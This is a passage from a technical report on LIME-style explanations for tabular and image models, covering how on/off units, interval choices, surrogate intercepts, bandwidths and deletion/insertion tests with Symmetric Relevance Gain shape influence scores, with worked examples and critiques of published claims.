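$$\beta_1 + \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}}\,\beta_2 = \bar{y}_{\text{sugar}}, \qquad \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{01}}\,\beta_1 + \beta_2 = \bar{y}_{\text{fat}}$$

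Here $\bar{y}_{\text{sugar}}$ is the model's average prediction over the groups (1, 1) and (1, 0), and $\bar{y}_{\text{fat}}$ is its average over (1, 1) and (0, 1). If all four groups are the same size, both fractions are 1/2 and the averages are 0.75 and 0.70. The solution is

$$\beta_1 = \frac{0.75 - 0.5 \times 0.70}{1 - 0.25} = 0.533, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{0.70 - 0.5 \times 0.75}{1 - 0.25} = 0.433$$

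A surrogate without an intercept always predicts 0 for the group that matches on neither feature, so that group does not appear in these equations and cannot affect the coefficients.

However, the scores are hard to interpret because they also reflect the model's general level. For example, a model that gives every food 0.6 uses neither sugar nor fat, but with equal counts this surrogate would give each a score of 0.4.

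### The fit with an intercept

LIME's surrogate includes an intercept $\beta_0$, which adds a third condition: the surrogate must also match the model's average over all the foods. Sokol and Flach leave the solution as the inverse of a 3 × 3 matrix. Multiplying it out gives a more readable form:

$$\beta_1 = \frac{h_1\,(y_{11} - y_{01}) + h_0\,(y_{10} - y_{00})}{h_1 + h_0}, \qquad h_1 = \frac{n_{11}n_{01}}{n_{11}+n_{01}}, \quad h_0 = \frac{n_{10}n_{00}}{n_{10}+n_{00}}$$

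The score for sugar is thus a weighted average of the effect of matching on sugar among foods that match on fat (0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4) and among foods that do not (0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5). With equal counts, $h_1$ and $h_0$ are equal and the score is 0.45. The corresponding effects for fat are 0.3 and 0.4, so its score is 0.35. The intercept is 0.125.

With an intercept, a model that gives every food 0.6 gets two scores of zero, as it should.

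### Rows that share no interval with the explained row

Sokol and Flach state that rows with the vector (0, 0) can affect only the intercept, not the feature coefficients. They reason that when every unit is off, only the intercept is left in the surrogate. A simple check is to change the model's predictions for these rows and refit the surrogate. This check is original to this report.

Suppose that the average prediction for foods that match on neither feature is 0.5 instead of 0.1, and that everything else stays the same. With equal counts, the results are:

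| Surrogate | $y_{00}$ | Score for sugar | Score for fat | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without intercept | 0.1 | 0.533 | 0.433 | – |
| Without intercept | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.433 | – |
| With intercept | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| With intercept | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.425 |

The statement holds for the surrogate without an intercept but not for the one with an intercept. In the joint fit, raising $y_{00}$ by 0.4 raises the intercept by 0.3 and lowers both coefficients by 0.2. The intercept is added to the prediction for every food, including those that match on one or both features. When it rises, the coefficients must fall to keep the surrogate from predicting too much for these other three groups.

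Sokol and Flach's formula is correct and gives the same numbers. It contains the average prediction over all rows, and inverting the matrix spreads this average across all the coefficients. Their mistake is only in interpreting the formula, but it matters in practice because LIME fits an intercept.

They also claim, correctly, that the boundaries between the other intervals make no difference if the rows stay the same. For instance, cutting "80 g or more" into two intervals leaves every vector unchanged, because both new intervals still count as absent. In LIME the cut would have an effect, but only because it would change which foods LIME samples.

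### The same predictions with different counts

Equal counts are unusual for tables. Because a feature with four intervals matches in only a quarter of LIME's samples, the counts $n_{11}$, $n_{10}$, $n_{01}$ and $n_{00}$ for two features are in the ratio 1:3:3:9. This makes $h_0$ three times as large as $h_1$, so with the original four predictions,

$$\beta_1 = \frac{0.4 + 3 \times 0.5}{4} = 0.475, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{0.3 + 3 \times 0.4}{4} = 0.375$$

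The scores were 0.45 and 0.35 with equal counts. The increase is small because sugar has nearly the same effect whether or not fat matches. If the two effects were identical, the counts would not matter.

The same is true for any number of features. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) studies the problem in game theory, where players who may or may not join a coalition take the place of features. It assumes that players join independently, each with a fixed probability, and fits the best linear approximation to the coalition's payoff. A player's coefficient is then the average change in payoff when that player joins, with each coalition of the other players weighted by its probability. If every player joins with probability 1/2, this is the Banzhaf index, an established measure of voting power.

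In the food example, let $p$ be the probability that a feature matches. The score for sugar is then

$$\beta_1 = p\,(y_{11} - y_{01}) + (1-p)\,(y_{10} - y_{00})$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the score approaches the leave-one-out score of 0.4, because nearly all the other features are in place when sugar jumps. The following scores for sugar come from three models that differ only in their predictions for foods that match on neither feature:

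| Probability of a match | $y_{00}$ = 0.1 | $y_{00}$ = 0.5 | $y_{00}$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.475 | 0.175 | −0.05 |
| 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Close to 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the last column, the sampling alone determines whether the food's sugar content appears as evidence for or against "confectionery". An influence score therefore depends on both the model and the rows the analyst tried it on, and a reader can't separate their effects without knowing how the rows were sampled.

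With more features, scores under the 1/4 rule depend even less on what happens near the explained row. If there are ten features, the leave-one-out comparison, in which the other nine all match, has a weight of $(1/4)^9$, or about four in a million. If $p$ were $1/2$, its weight would be one in 512.

Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a majority vote among three players. Their formula gives each player a coefficient of 0.5 if the others each join with probability 1/2, and 0.375 if they each join with probability 1/4. A table model that accepts an applicant who meets at least two of three conditions would behave the same way. For an applicant who meets all three, every leave-one-out score would be zero, as in "1 OR 1".

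The regression still gives a reasonable summary, an average over a stated range of circumstances, and an analyst who prefers another value of $p$ can reweight the rows. But moving $p$ close to 1 puts nearly all the weight on a few rows, which makes the scores noisy unless the analyst also draws more rows close to the explained one.

### Two sets of intervals, one explanation

Sokol and Flach use the dependence on counts to show that the quality of the intervals can become almost irrelevant. Their toy dataset has 24 evenly spaced points in two colours. One set of intervals ignores the model's predictions, while the other follows the border between the colours. Sokol and Flach then add six points to two of the cells in the second set.

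| Intervals | $n_{11}$ | $n_{10}$ | $n_{01}$ | $n_{11}/(n_{11}+n_{10})$ | $n_{11}/(n_{11}+n_{01})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring predictions | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Following predictions, six points added | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A surrogate without an intercept depends on the counts only through the two ratios in the last columns. If the average predictions $\bar{y}_{\text{sugar}}$ and $\bar{y}_{\text{fat}}$, or their equivalents in this dataset, are also the same, the two explanations are identical. Sokol and Flach add that this is easier to arrange when the model returns only class labels, because each added point then only has to be on the right side of the model's decision boundary.

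The example is limited to surrogates without an intercept, but it also works with one. Subtracting the counts in the table from the totals of 24 and 30 points leaves 8 and 10 points that match on neither feature. Each of the four groups therefore makes up the same share of the points in both cases, and the explanations agree if the overall average prediction agrees too.

The example shows what a dishonest analyst could do, not what usually happens, because the six points had to be added in the right places. But averages can hide important differences even without interference. Suppose another model averages 0.5 for foods that match on both features, 1.0 for those that match only on sugar and 0.9 for those that match only on fat. With equal counts and no intercept, the coefficients for sugar and fat are again 0.533 and 0.433, because foods that match on sugar still average 0.75 and foods that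 match on fat still average 0.70. Yet the explained food's probability would rise if either value jumped, so both leave-one-out scores are negative (−0.4 for sugar and −0.5 for fat).

An intercept makes this kind of coincidence rarer but does not rule it out. Averages of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 give scores of 0.45 for sugar and 0.35 for fat, and so do averages of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0, although the leave-one-out scores are 0.4 and 0.3 in the first case and 0.2 and 0.1 in the second. The two models differ only in how sugar and fat act together, which a decision tree can represent but a linear surrogate cannot.

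### The limit of LIME's table scores

LIME adds distance weights to this regression and usually has many more features. Garreau and von Luxburg prove what its coefficients approach as the number of sampled rows grows. They assume that every feature is numerical and has $p$ equally likely intervals, that the explained row lies within the range of the training data, that the model's output is bounded over this range, and that the regression has no penalty on large coefficients. (From here on, $p$ is the number of intervals.) Their general formula can be rearranged as

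$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid z_j = 0]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average in which each row counts in proportion to its LIME weight. This extends the formula for very wide weighting to any bandwidth. In the example above, very wide weighting gives 0.475 for sugar, as the four-group formula did.

The assumptions are mild for most models. LIME penalises large coefficients by default, but with 5,000 samples the penalty is too weak to matter at normal bandwidths. In an experiment with a linear model, the default penalty of 1 had no visible effect, while a penalty of 1,000 pulled the coefficients towards zero.

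The theorem's guarantee about the number of samples is much less useful. For ten features with four intervals each and a model whose output stays between 0 and 1, it requires about $10^{20}$ rows for a 95% chance of an error below 0.1. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments on linear models with 10 and 20 features, 5,000 rows were enough for the average of 100 runs to match the predicted scores closely.

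They also bound how far the explanations of two similar models can differ. With ten features, four intervals and their default bandwidth, if two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.01, the limits of their coefficient vectors are at most about 0.14 apart. Small numerical errors in a model's output therefore cannot change its explanation much.

### Additive and linear models

A model is additive if it is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the score of a feature then depends only on that feature's own function. It is the average of the function over the explained interval minus its average over the other intervals. For a linear model that multiplies feature $j$ by $\lambda_j$, this becomes

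$$\beta_j = \lambda_j\left(m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}}\right)$$

where $m_{\text{in}}$ is the average sampled value in the explained interval, and $m_{\text{out}}$ is the mean of the other intervals' averages. The bandwidth cancels out, so it has no effect on the scores of an additive model.

The score is proportional to the feature's weight in the model, but the factor varies a great deal from row to row. Suppose a model adds 0.01 per gram of sugar, and the four sugar intervals average 10, 30, 55 and 85 g. The score for sugar is −0.47 for a food in the lowest interval, −0.20 in the second, 0.13 in the third and 0.53 in the highest. The score is near zero when the interval's average is close to the mean of the other intervals' averages, as it is for the middle of five equal intervals.

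LIME gives unused features a score of zero because it draws features independently, so a surrogate fitted to real rows can give them a nonzero score. Suppose again that a model uses sugar but not carbohydrates. For foods in the explained sugar interval, the model's average output is 0.6, whether or not their carbohydrates match. Among the other foods, those with matching carbohydrates tend to have sugar content closer to the explained interval, and their average output is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the rest. If all four groups are the same size, the surrogate's score for carbohydrates is the average of the two differences, (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1.

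### Scores from a distant part of the table

A feature can get a high score because of the model's behaviour far from the explained row, if that distant region shares the row's interval for the feature. Suppose a model has two features, sugar and fat, each cut into four intervals, and returns 1 in one of the 16 cells and 0 in the others. The explained food is in that cell's sugar interval, but its fat content is three intervals away. The model returns 0 for this food, and would still return 0 if only its sugar moved to another interval.

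With a very wide bandwidth, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula nevertheless gives sugar a score of 0.25, because the model returns 1 in one of the four cells with the food's sugar interval and in none of the other twelve. Sugar would get the same score for a food inside the special cell. The researchers saw the same effect when they explained a regression tree with one region of high predictions. Rows far from that region still had a high score on the feature they shared with it.

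They consider this undesirable, though they expect it to be less visible in tables with many features, where such alignments are less common. They suggest using weights that depend on the distance between the actual values, not just on the number of matching features. But their earlier paper shows that such weights can create another problem.

### When the bandwidth makes a feature disappear

In LIME's default weighting, the bandwidth $\nu$ changes how much rows with many matches count. For ten features with four intervals each, the weights raise the effective probability of a match only from 0.25 to about 0.26. A narrower bandwidth raises it further and moves every score towards its leave-one-out score. In the model with $y_{00} = 0.8$, the score for sugar is −0.04 at $\nu = 2$ and 0.05 at $\nu = 0.8$. Garreau and von Luxburg found a similar change of sign when they explained a model trained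 on wine data, and they call it worrying. They recommend large bandwidths and consider the default satisfactory.

They also claim that all the coefficients approach zero as the bandwidth does. This cannot be true of their formula in general, because their result for linear models does not contain the bandwidth. In the two-feature example, the formula approaches the leave-one-out scores, 0.4 for sugar and 0.3 for fat. The coefficients in their wine experiment went to zero, but probably because of the penalty in LIME's regression. When nearly every row has a weight close to zero, even a weak penalty dominates the fit.

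Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier analysis assumes a linear model and normally distributed features. The score is again the model's weight times the difference between the average value inside the explained interval and the average outside it, but both averages now count values near the explained value more heavily. The bandwidth therefore affects the score even though the model is linear.

In one experiment, the model was $10x_1 - 10x_2$, and eight other features had no effect. With $\nu = 1$, the theoretical scores were 11.4 for the first feature and −4.1 for the second, although the model depends equally on both. With $\nu = 0.53$, the second feature's score was zero and the first's was not, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the model ignores $x_2$.

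For a value $\xi$ in an interval with midpoint $m$, the score disappears when

$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{\xi - m}{m - \mu}$$

This is possible only if the right-hand side is positive, which means that the midpoint lies between the training mean and the explained value. As an example, take a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an explained value of 0.5, in the quartile interval from 0 to 0.67. The formula then gives the following scores for different bandwidths:

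| Bandwidth | Score as a multiple of the model's weight |
|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.19 |

At the narrowest bandwidth, the score has the opposite sign to the feature's weight in the model. The explained value is closer to the top of its interval than to the bottom, so most of the rows that count as "absent" have slightly higher values. The negative score is correct in that the prediction is lower inside the interval than for those rows, but a reader may think that higher values of the feature lower the prediction, when they raise it. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that the scores are proportional to the model's partial derivatives and that LIME therefore finds meaningful features. Only features with a nonzero partial derivative can receive a nonzero score, but the factor of proportionality can be zero or negative.

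They also prove that the surrogate's prediction for the explained row generally differs from the model's, and that taking more samples does not remove the error. Their theorem does not give a principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they advise against relying much on the size of the coefficients.

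## Choosing the intervals for a table

LIME's default quartile intervals depend on how the values are distributed, not on what the model predicts. Sokol and Flach consider this a poor default and argue that the cuts should be based on the model's predictions and chosen separately for each row being explained.

### Four ways to cut the same feature

Take 16 invented foods that combine eight sugar contents with two fat contents. A model labels some of them as confectionery:

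| | 5 g sugar | 15 g | 25 g | 35 g | 45 g | 55 g | 65 g | 75 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 g fat | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 g fat | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

A food counts as confectionery if it has at least 30 g of sugar and at least 20 g of fat, or at least 50 g of sugar if it has less fat. The analyst wants to explain why the model labels a new food with 32 g of sugar and 30 g of fat as confectionery. Fat needs only one cut, at 20 g, but sugar can be cut into intervals in several ways.

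Cutting at the quartiles of all 16 foods gives boundaries at 20, 40 and 60 g, but the predictions change at 30 and 50 g. An analyst who looks at the predictions would cut there instead. Sokol and Flach call the first approach distribution-aware, or unsupervised, and the second class-aware, or supervised.

Either approach can also be local. Suppose the analyst considers only foods within 20 g of the explained food's sugar content, which leaves the eight foods with 15 to 45 g. The quartile cuts move to 20, 30 and 40 g. Cutting where the predictions change now gives a single cut at 30 g, because the change at 50 g is outside this range.

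The same intervals can be used for every row of a table, because "30 to 50 g of sugar" means the same for every food. Sharing them also makes it easier to compare the explanations of two foods. Sokol and Flach compare reusing intervals to segmenting one photograph and applying the outlines to unrelated ones. That comparison goes too far, because the outline of a dog means nothing in a photograph of a car. However, a few intervals for the whole table cannot follow a complicated model closely everywhere.

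### Measuring how uniform the cells are

To compare sets of intervals, Sokol and Flach measure how similar the predictions are inside each cell. If the model returns labels, they use the Gini impurity. If it returns numbers, such as probabilities or prices, they use the mean squared error around the cell's average. For a cell $H$,

$$G(H) = \sum_{c} p_c\,(1 - p_c), \qquad M(H) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{y \in H} (y - \bar{y})^2$$

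where $|H|$ is the number of rows in the cell, $p_c$ is the share of them with label $c$, and $\bar{y}$ is the average prediction. Both measures are zero when all the predictions in the cell are the same. The Gini impurity is also the chance that two rows drawn at random from the cell, with replacement, have different labels. The score for the whole set of cells is an average weighted by cell size:

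$$Q = \frac{\sum_H |H|\, L(H)}{\sum_H |H|}$$

with $L$ standing for whichever of the two measures applies.

The quartile cuts for all 16 foods, together with the fat cut, produce eight cells of two foods each. Six cells are pure. The other two contain one food of each label, so each has an impurity of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The average impurity across the 16 foods is (2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5)/16 = 0.125.

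The two measures can rank cells differently. A cell with predicted probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 has a Gini impurity of 0.5, the highest possible for two labels, but a squared error of 0.0001. A cell with 0.51 and 0.99 has a Gini impurity of zero and a squared error of 0.058. When the model returns probabilities, squared error is the better choice because influence scores also depend on the probabilities.

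The next table compares all four sets of cuts. It also gives the impurity after the on/off vector has merged all the other intervals into "absent", and the score that an equally weighted linear surrogate with an intercept assigns to sugar.

| Foods used | Basis of the cuts | Sugar cuts | Cells | Impurity of cells | Impurity after merging | Score for sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | Quartiles | 20, 40, 60 g | 8 | 0.125 | 0.417 | −0.33 |
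| All 16 | Predictions | 30, 50 g | 6 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 8 nearby | Quartiles | 20, 30, 40 g | 8 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| 8 nearby | Predictions | 30 g | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

For the same model and the same food, sugar's score ranges from −0.33 to 0.50. In the second row, the cells are perfectly pure, yet sugar scores zero because merging groups foods with little sugar with very sweet ones. The cells in the third row are pure only because each contains a single food.

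### Quartiles against decision trees on four datasets

Sokol and Flach used these measures to compare LIME's quartiles with the cells of a decision tree. A decision tree splits the rows on one feature at a time and chooses each split to make the resulting groups as uniform as possible. Its final groups, or leaves, are also hyper-rectangles. They used two datasets whose target is a label (wine recognition and breast cancer diagnosis) and two whose target is a number (Boston house prices and diabetes progression). For the local versions, a row's neighbourhood contained every row whose distance from it was within 30% of the largest distance between any two rows in the dataset.

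On all four datasets, trees reached a comparable purity with far fewer regions. For the two numerical targets, Sokol and Flach report how many leaves a tree needed to become purer than the quartile cells, before any merging:

| Dataset | Scope | Quartile cells in use | Tree leaves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Whole dataset | 441 | 80 |
| Housing | Neighbourhood | 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes | Whole dataset | 428 | 224 |
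| Diabetes | Neighbourhood | 245 | 112 |

These figures look less impressive given how small the datasets are. The diabetes data have only 442 rows spread over 428 occupied cells, so at least 414 rows are alone in their cell and have a squared error of zero. If the targets were pure noise, cells chosen without using the targets would leave about $1 - K/N$ of the variance unexplained, where $K$ is the number of occupied cells and $N$ the number of rows. That is 3% for diabetes and 13% for housing, which has 506 rows. The quartile cells would therefore look almost pure whatever the target was, and a tree that matches them on the diabetes data has about two rows per leaf. Neither partition gives a person a usable set of concepts.

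The neighbourhoods were not very local either. Every occupied cell contains at least one row, so the largest housing neighbourhood contained at least 337 of the 506 rows, about two thirds of the dataset.

The scoring also favours trees. The splits minimise the same impurity that Sokol and Flach use to compare the methods, and they measure it on the rows used to fit the tree. They call this fair because the quartile method also has access to the whole dataset. But quartiles use only the feature values, so they cannot memorise the targets as a tree with enough leaves can. Measuring impurity on new rows would show how much of the tree's advantage remains. This is easy in a real explanation, since the analyst can generate more rows and run the model on them.

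However, Sokol and Flach's experiment used the true labels and values instead of a model's predictions. They state that this does not affect the validity of the results. That is reasonable for the general finding that trees follow a target more closely than quartiles do. But the number of leaves would probably change, because a model's predictions are often smoother than the data it learned from. A linear model could also require many leaves, since a tree has to approximate a sloping boundary with rectangles.

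Another difficulty is that the experiment changes both whether the cuts use the target and whether they form a grid. Quartiles ignore the target and form a grid, so a cut on sugar applies to the whole table. A tree can cut sugar in one branch and not in another. In the food example, quartiles for all 16 foods give eight cells, and cuts based on predictions give a pure grid of six. A tree needs only four leaves: less than 30 g of sugar, 50 g or more, and the middle range divided by fat. Part of the trees' advantage therefore comes from abandoning the grid, which an analyst cannot do while keeping one on/off unit per feature.

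### Supervised intervals that already existed

LIME has an option for supervised intervals, although Sokol and Flach, who criticise the package, write that to the best of their knowledge such intervals are absent from the explainability literature. LIME's documentation lists quartile, decile and entropy intervals, and users can also supply their own method. The supervised option uses entropy, which, like the Gini impurity, is zero when all labels in a group are the same. This option fits a small decision tree to each feature and uses the tree's splits as cuts.

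The option also predates the claim. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) had already tested it on a decision tree with known rules, and an early entry in LIME's *Releases* mentions a fix to it. The general technique goes back at least to Fayyad and Irani's 1993 work, which Ruiz implemented in Python in *Discretization MDLP*.

The claim is partly defensible because the entropy option uses the `training_labels` that the user passes in, which are normally the true labels of the training rows. The resulting intervals follow the data and may miss a threshold that the model has learned wrongly. If a lender's model treats applicants aged 50 and over differently, although repayment doesn't change at that age, the true labels give no reason to cut at 50. An analyst can avoid this by passing the model's predictions instead. *Cutpurse* (2026), which studies how attackers can copy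 a model using its explanations, does this with predictions for two inputs per class. Its results concern the quality of the copy, so they don't show whether the explanations improve.

Another package comes much closer to what Sokol and Flach recommend. localModel, a variant of LIME for the R programming language, makes new intervals for each explained row from the model's own answers. ModelOriented's *Methodology behind localModel package* describes the steps for a numerical feature:

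1. Keep the other features of the explained row fixed, vary this one and record the model's predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree of depth two or less to the resulting curve.
3. Treat the interval that contains the explained value as "present" and all other values as "absent".
4. To build a perturbed row, draw a real value of the feature from the "present" or the "absent" group in the original dataset.

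For the food with 32 g of sugar and 30 g of fat, the curve for sugar has one jump, at 30 g, so localModel would find the cut that gave the best result in the table without requiring the analyst to define a neighbourhood. ModelOriented's *Package* page dates this description to December 2018, five years before Sokol and Flach's article appeared. Biecek and Staniak (2021), in *localModel*, summarise the approach as using the "local rather than global behaviour" of each feature. The claim that such intervals were absent is therefore wrong, although using them in LIME's default settings would still be new.

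Both packages choose intervals one feature at a time, so they can miss a boundary. If an applicant meets all three conditions and any two are enough, changing one feature doesn't change the prediction, so every curve in localModel is flat and the tree has nowhere to split. With LIME's entropy option, if a model gives a positive prediction only when exactly one of two features is high, each feature may appear unrelated to the labels on its own.

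### Why three intervals can be enough

The interval containing the explained value has at most two edges. The on/off vector merges everything outside that interval, so only three ranges matter for a single row: below the interval, inside it and above it. Sokol and Flach conclude that cutting a feature into more than three intervals is not necessarily beneficial, and that the edges around the explained value matter most.

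The three-interval argument applies to one row at a time. Suppose an insurance model changes its premium at the ages of 25, 40, 60 and 75. Explaining a 50-year-old's premium requires only the cuts at 40 and 60, but intervals shared by all drivers require all four. The argument therefore supports making new intervals for every row, not replacing LIME's shared quartiles with shared thirds.

In LIME, extra intervals can even do harm, because the package usually gives each interval about the same chance of being drawn. With ten features cut into quartiles, about 280 of 5,000 sampled rows share no interval with the explained row. With deciles, which the package also offers, about 1,740 do not. All of these rows have the same vector of zeros, so with deciles about a third of the model calls go to a single point in the surrogate's data.

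Fewer than three intervals may be even better. If the analyst uses all 16 foods but cuts sugar only at 30 g, the score for sugar is 0.8 instead of 0. The cells are less pure than with cuts at 30 and 50 g (an impurity of 0.15 against 0), but the merged groups are purer (0.15 against 0.375) because two intervals leave nothing to merge. An analyst who wants a linear surrogate should therefore measure purity after merging, since choosing the purest cells can select the wrong cuts.

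The alternative is to stop merging and give each jump out of the explained interval its own coefficient. With cuts at 30 and 50 g, the jumps down and up have effects of −0.5 and 0.5 instead of a single score of zero. This makes the explanation longer, since ten features with four intervals each need 30 coefficients instead of 10.

As a compromise, Sokol and Flach suggest merging intervals by meaning instead of position. Blood pressure readings that are too low and too high are not adjacent, but a doctor may be content with one "abnormal" unit for both. Rounding cuts learned from predictions may also be worthwhile. A threshold of 30 g is easier to remember than 31.7 g, and the loss in purity is easy to check.

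If the surrogate only adds up separate effects, none of these encodings can represent how two features act together. RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in 2008, extracts rules from an ensemble of trees and gives each rule a coefficient in a linear model, so "at least 30 g of sugar and at least 20 g of fat" can have its own score. But rules often overlap, as Sokol and Flach point out, so the analyst cannot switch one off without affecting others, as with overlapping n-grams in text.

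### Surrogates that keep cells whole

A decision tree can serve as the surrogate. It finds its own intervals, so there is no on/off vector to convert back into a row, and it can treat a combination of features differently from each feature alone. The four-leaf tree reproduces the predictions for all 16 foods. The explained food follows the path "30 to 50 g of sugar and at least 20 g of fat". In this tree, reducing the sugar to below 30 g or the fat to below 20 g changes the prediction. The tree can also rank the features by how much they reduce impurity. Sugar accounts for 75% of the reduction and fat for 25%, though these shares describe the whole tree and not this one food.

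Sokol and Flach (2020) developed this idea into *LIMEtree*, an explainer whose tree predicts the scores of several classes at once. LIME fits a separate linear surrogate for each class, so the reader has to work out how the explanations relate. A shared tree uses the same conditions for all the classes. Readers can also use the tree to answer what-if questions and to find similar examples in the same leaf.

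They give an example of what a linear surrogate misses. LIME assigned scores of 0.4 and 0.3 to two adjacent segments in the "Eskimo dog" photograph. The network gave the label 77% when only the higher-scoring segment was uncovered. Uncovering the other segment raised this only to 81%, a much smaller increase than a score of 0.3 suggests. A tree can give the lower-scoring segment a large effect when the higher-scoring one is hidden and a small effect when that one is visible.

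LIMEtree can match the model perfectly under certain conditions, but this can take many leaves. Two words need at most four leaves, which is enough to reproduce all the scores for "not bad" and its fragments. Eleven image segments can need up to 2,048. The guarantee also depends on properties that image segments have but tables may lack, because one on/off vector for a table can stand for many rows with different predictions. Sokol and Flach tested LIMEtree on images, so their results are not evidence that tree surrogates explain tables better.

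The usual procedure for training a tree picks the best next split without looking ahead, so it may miss a pair of features that is useful only in combination. When two splits are almost equally good, a slightly different sample can also change the top of the tree. For the 16 foods, splitting sugar first at 30 g reduces the impurity exactly as much as splitting it first at 50 g. Both choices lead to the same leaves here, but a reader who sees only the first split would get a different impression from each.

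Rule methods describe one region around the explained row and leave out the rest of the tree. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, searches for conditions under which the prediction almost always stays the same while the other features vary. A rule's precision is the share of these cases in which the prediction stays the same, and its coverage is the share of inputs it applies to. Among the 16 foods, "at least 30 g of sugar" covers ten, eight of them confectionery, so its precision is 80%. Adding "at least 20 g of fat" raises the precision to 100% but reduces the coverage to five foods. The tree's path covers only two, because it includes an upper limit of 50 g that makes no difference for high-fat foods.

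LUX, another rule-based explainer, builds its rules from a decision tree fitted near the explained row. The settings that determine where the cuts fall include the neighbourhood size, 0.1 by default, and the tree's maximum depth, which has no default limit. The number of quantiles has the same role in LIME. A rule with whole conditions avoids merging "too little" with "too much", but the analyst still has to decide which rows the thresholds come from.

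## Comparing explanations built on different units and replacements

Explaining one prediction with different units and replacements may produce different explanations, leaving the analyst to choose between them. Researchers usually compare explanations using deletion and insertion scores. But computing these scores also requires removing units and replacing them with something, and the choice of replacement can determine which explanation scores best.

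### How the test's fill can pick the winner

Take an invented photograph to which a network gives a probability of 0.90 for "wolf". It has three segments: the snow, the wolf and a tree. A black fill hides the snow but leaves the wolf's outline visible. An inpainter removes the wolf completely but replaces the snow with more snow. Suppose that the effects of hiding several segments add up:

| Hidden segment | Fall in probability, black fill | Fall in probability, inpainter |
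|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.50 | 0 |
| Wolf | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Tree | 0.10 | 0.20 |

An explanation made with black ranks the snow first, then the wolf, then the tree. One made with the inpainter ranks the wolf first, then the tree, then the snow. If the deletion test uses black and follows the first ranking, the probability goes from 0.90 to 0.40, 0.10 and 0, which averages 0.35. The other scores follow in the same way:

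| Fill in the test | Fill in the explanation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Black | Inpainter | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Inpainter | Black | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Inpainter | Inpainter | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Each explanation scores best on the test that uses its own replacement method. When effects are additive, no other explanation can score better, because removing the units with the largest effects first keeps the probability as low as possible at every step. Real networks are not additive, so the advantage is not certain, but Pham and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared BERT replacements with plain deletion.

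### Symmetric Relevance Gain

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the results of such tests depend on their settings. ("Pixel flipping" means removing parts of an image in order of influence.) They built 40 versions of the test by combining five fills, four numbers of segments between 25 and 5,000, and two differently trained copies of ResNet-50. They used each version to rank six explanation methods and a random ordering on 100 photographs. The deletion score produced 17 different rankings and the insertion score 23. One comparison covered three methods, including integrated gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each pixel as a blank image turns into the photograph. Integrated gradients came first in two versions and last in two others.

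Much of this disagreement comes from how strongly the fill disturbs the network. Let $b$ be the average prediction when segments disappear in random order. A deletion score can beat a random ranking by at most $b$, and an insertion score by at most $1-b$. If black patches quickly ruin every prediction, $b$ may be only 0.1, which leaves the deletion test little room to separate good explanations from bad ones. If an inpainter keeps $b$ at 0.7, the insertion test has the narrower range. Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG) adds the two improvements, so that $b$ cancels:

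$$\text{SRG} = (\text{insertion} - b) + (b - \text{deletion}) = \text{insertion} - \text{deletion}$$

A random ranking scores zero on average, and the highest possible score is 1 for every fill. With SRG, the number of different rankings fell to seven, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The scores also varied less: for layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers, the standard deviation across the 40 versions was about 0.11 for each one-sided measure and 0.02 for SRG.

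SRG does not remove the advantage of a matching fill. In the wolf example, the winner by SRG (the last column of the table) still changes with the test. Blücher and colleagues found the same in real explanations when they calculated Shapley values with four fills and tested each set with all four. The matching fill came first in three of the SRG tests and was 0.0015 behind the best fill in the other. Shapley values based on the dataset's mean colour beat those based on a simple inpainter by 0.04 when the test used the mean colour, but lost by 0.07 when it used the inpainter.

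They find these results reassuring because, even with the worst mismatch, the Shapley values scored 0.40, ahead of layer-wise relevance propagation (0.35) and a leave-one-out method (0.33). That is a fair reply for someone choosing between families of methods, but it doesn't help an analyst choose between two fills.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, defend matched tests, which use the same fill as the explanation being tested. A score has meaning only relative to the fill used to compute it, so they argue that testing it with a different fill can add bias. This seems right for comparing two formulas or two sampling schemes that share a fill. But when the fills differ, a matched test only shows that each explanation works well for its own fill.

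Blücher and colleagues also use $b$ to judge the fills, and call a fill reliable if predictions stay high under random removal. A fill that hid nothing would do best by this standard, as it would if fills were judged by the realism of the inpainted images. A milder case appears in their own results, where segments from Segment Anything raised $b$ for the simple fills, probably because the outline of a hidden object still shows what it was.

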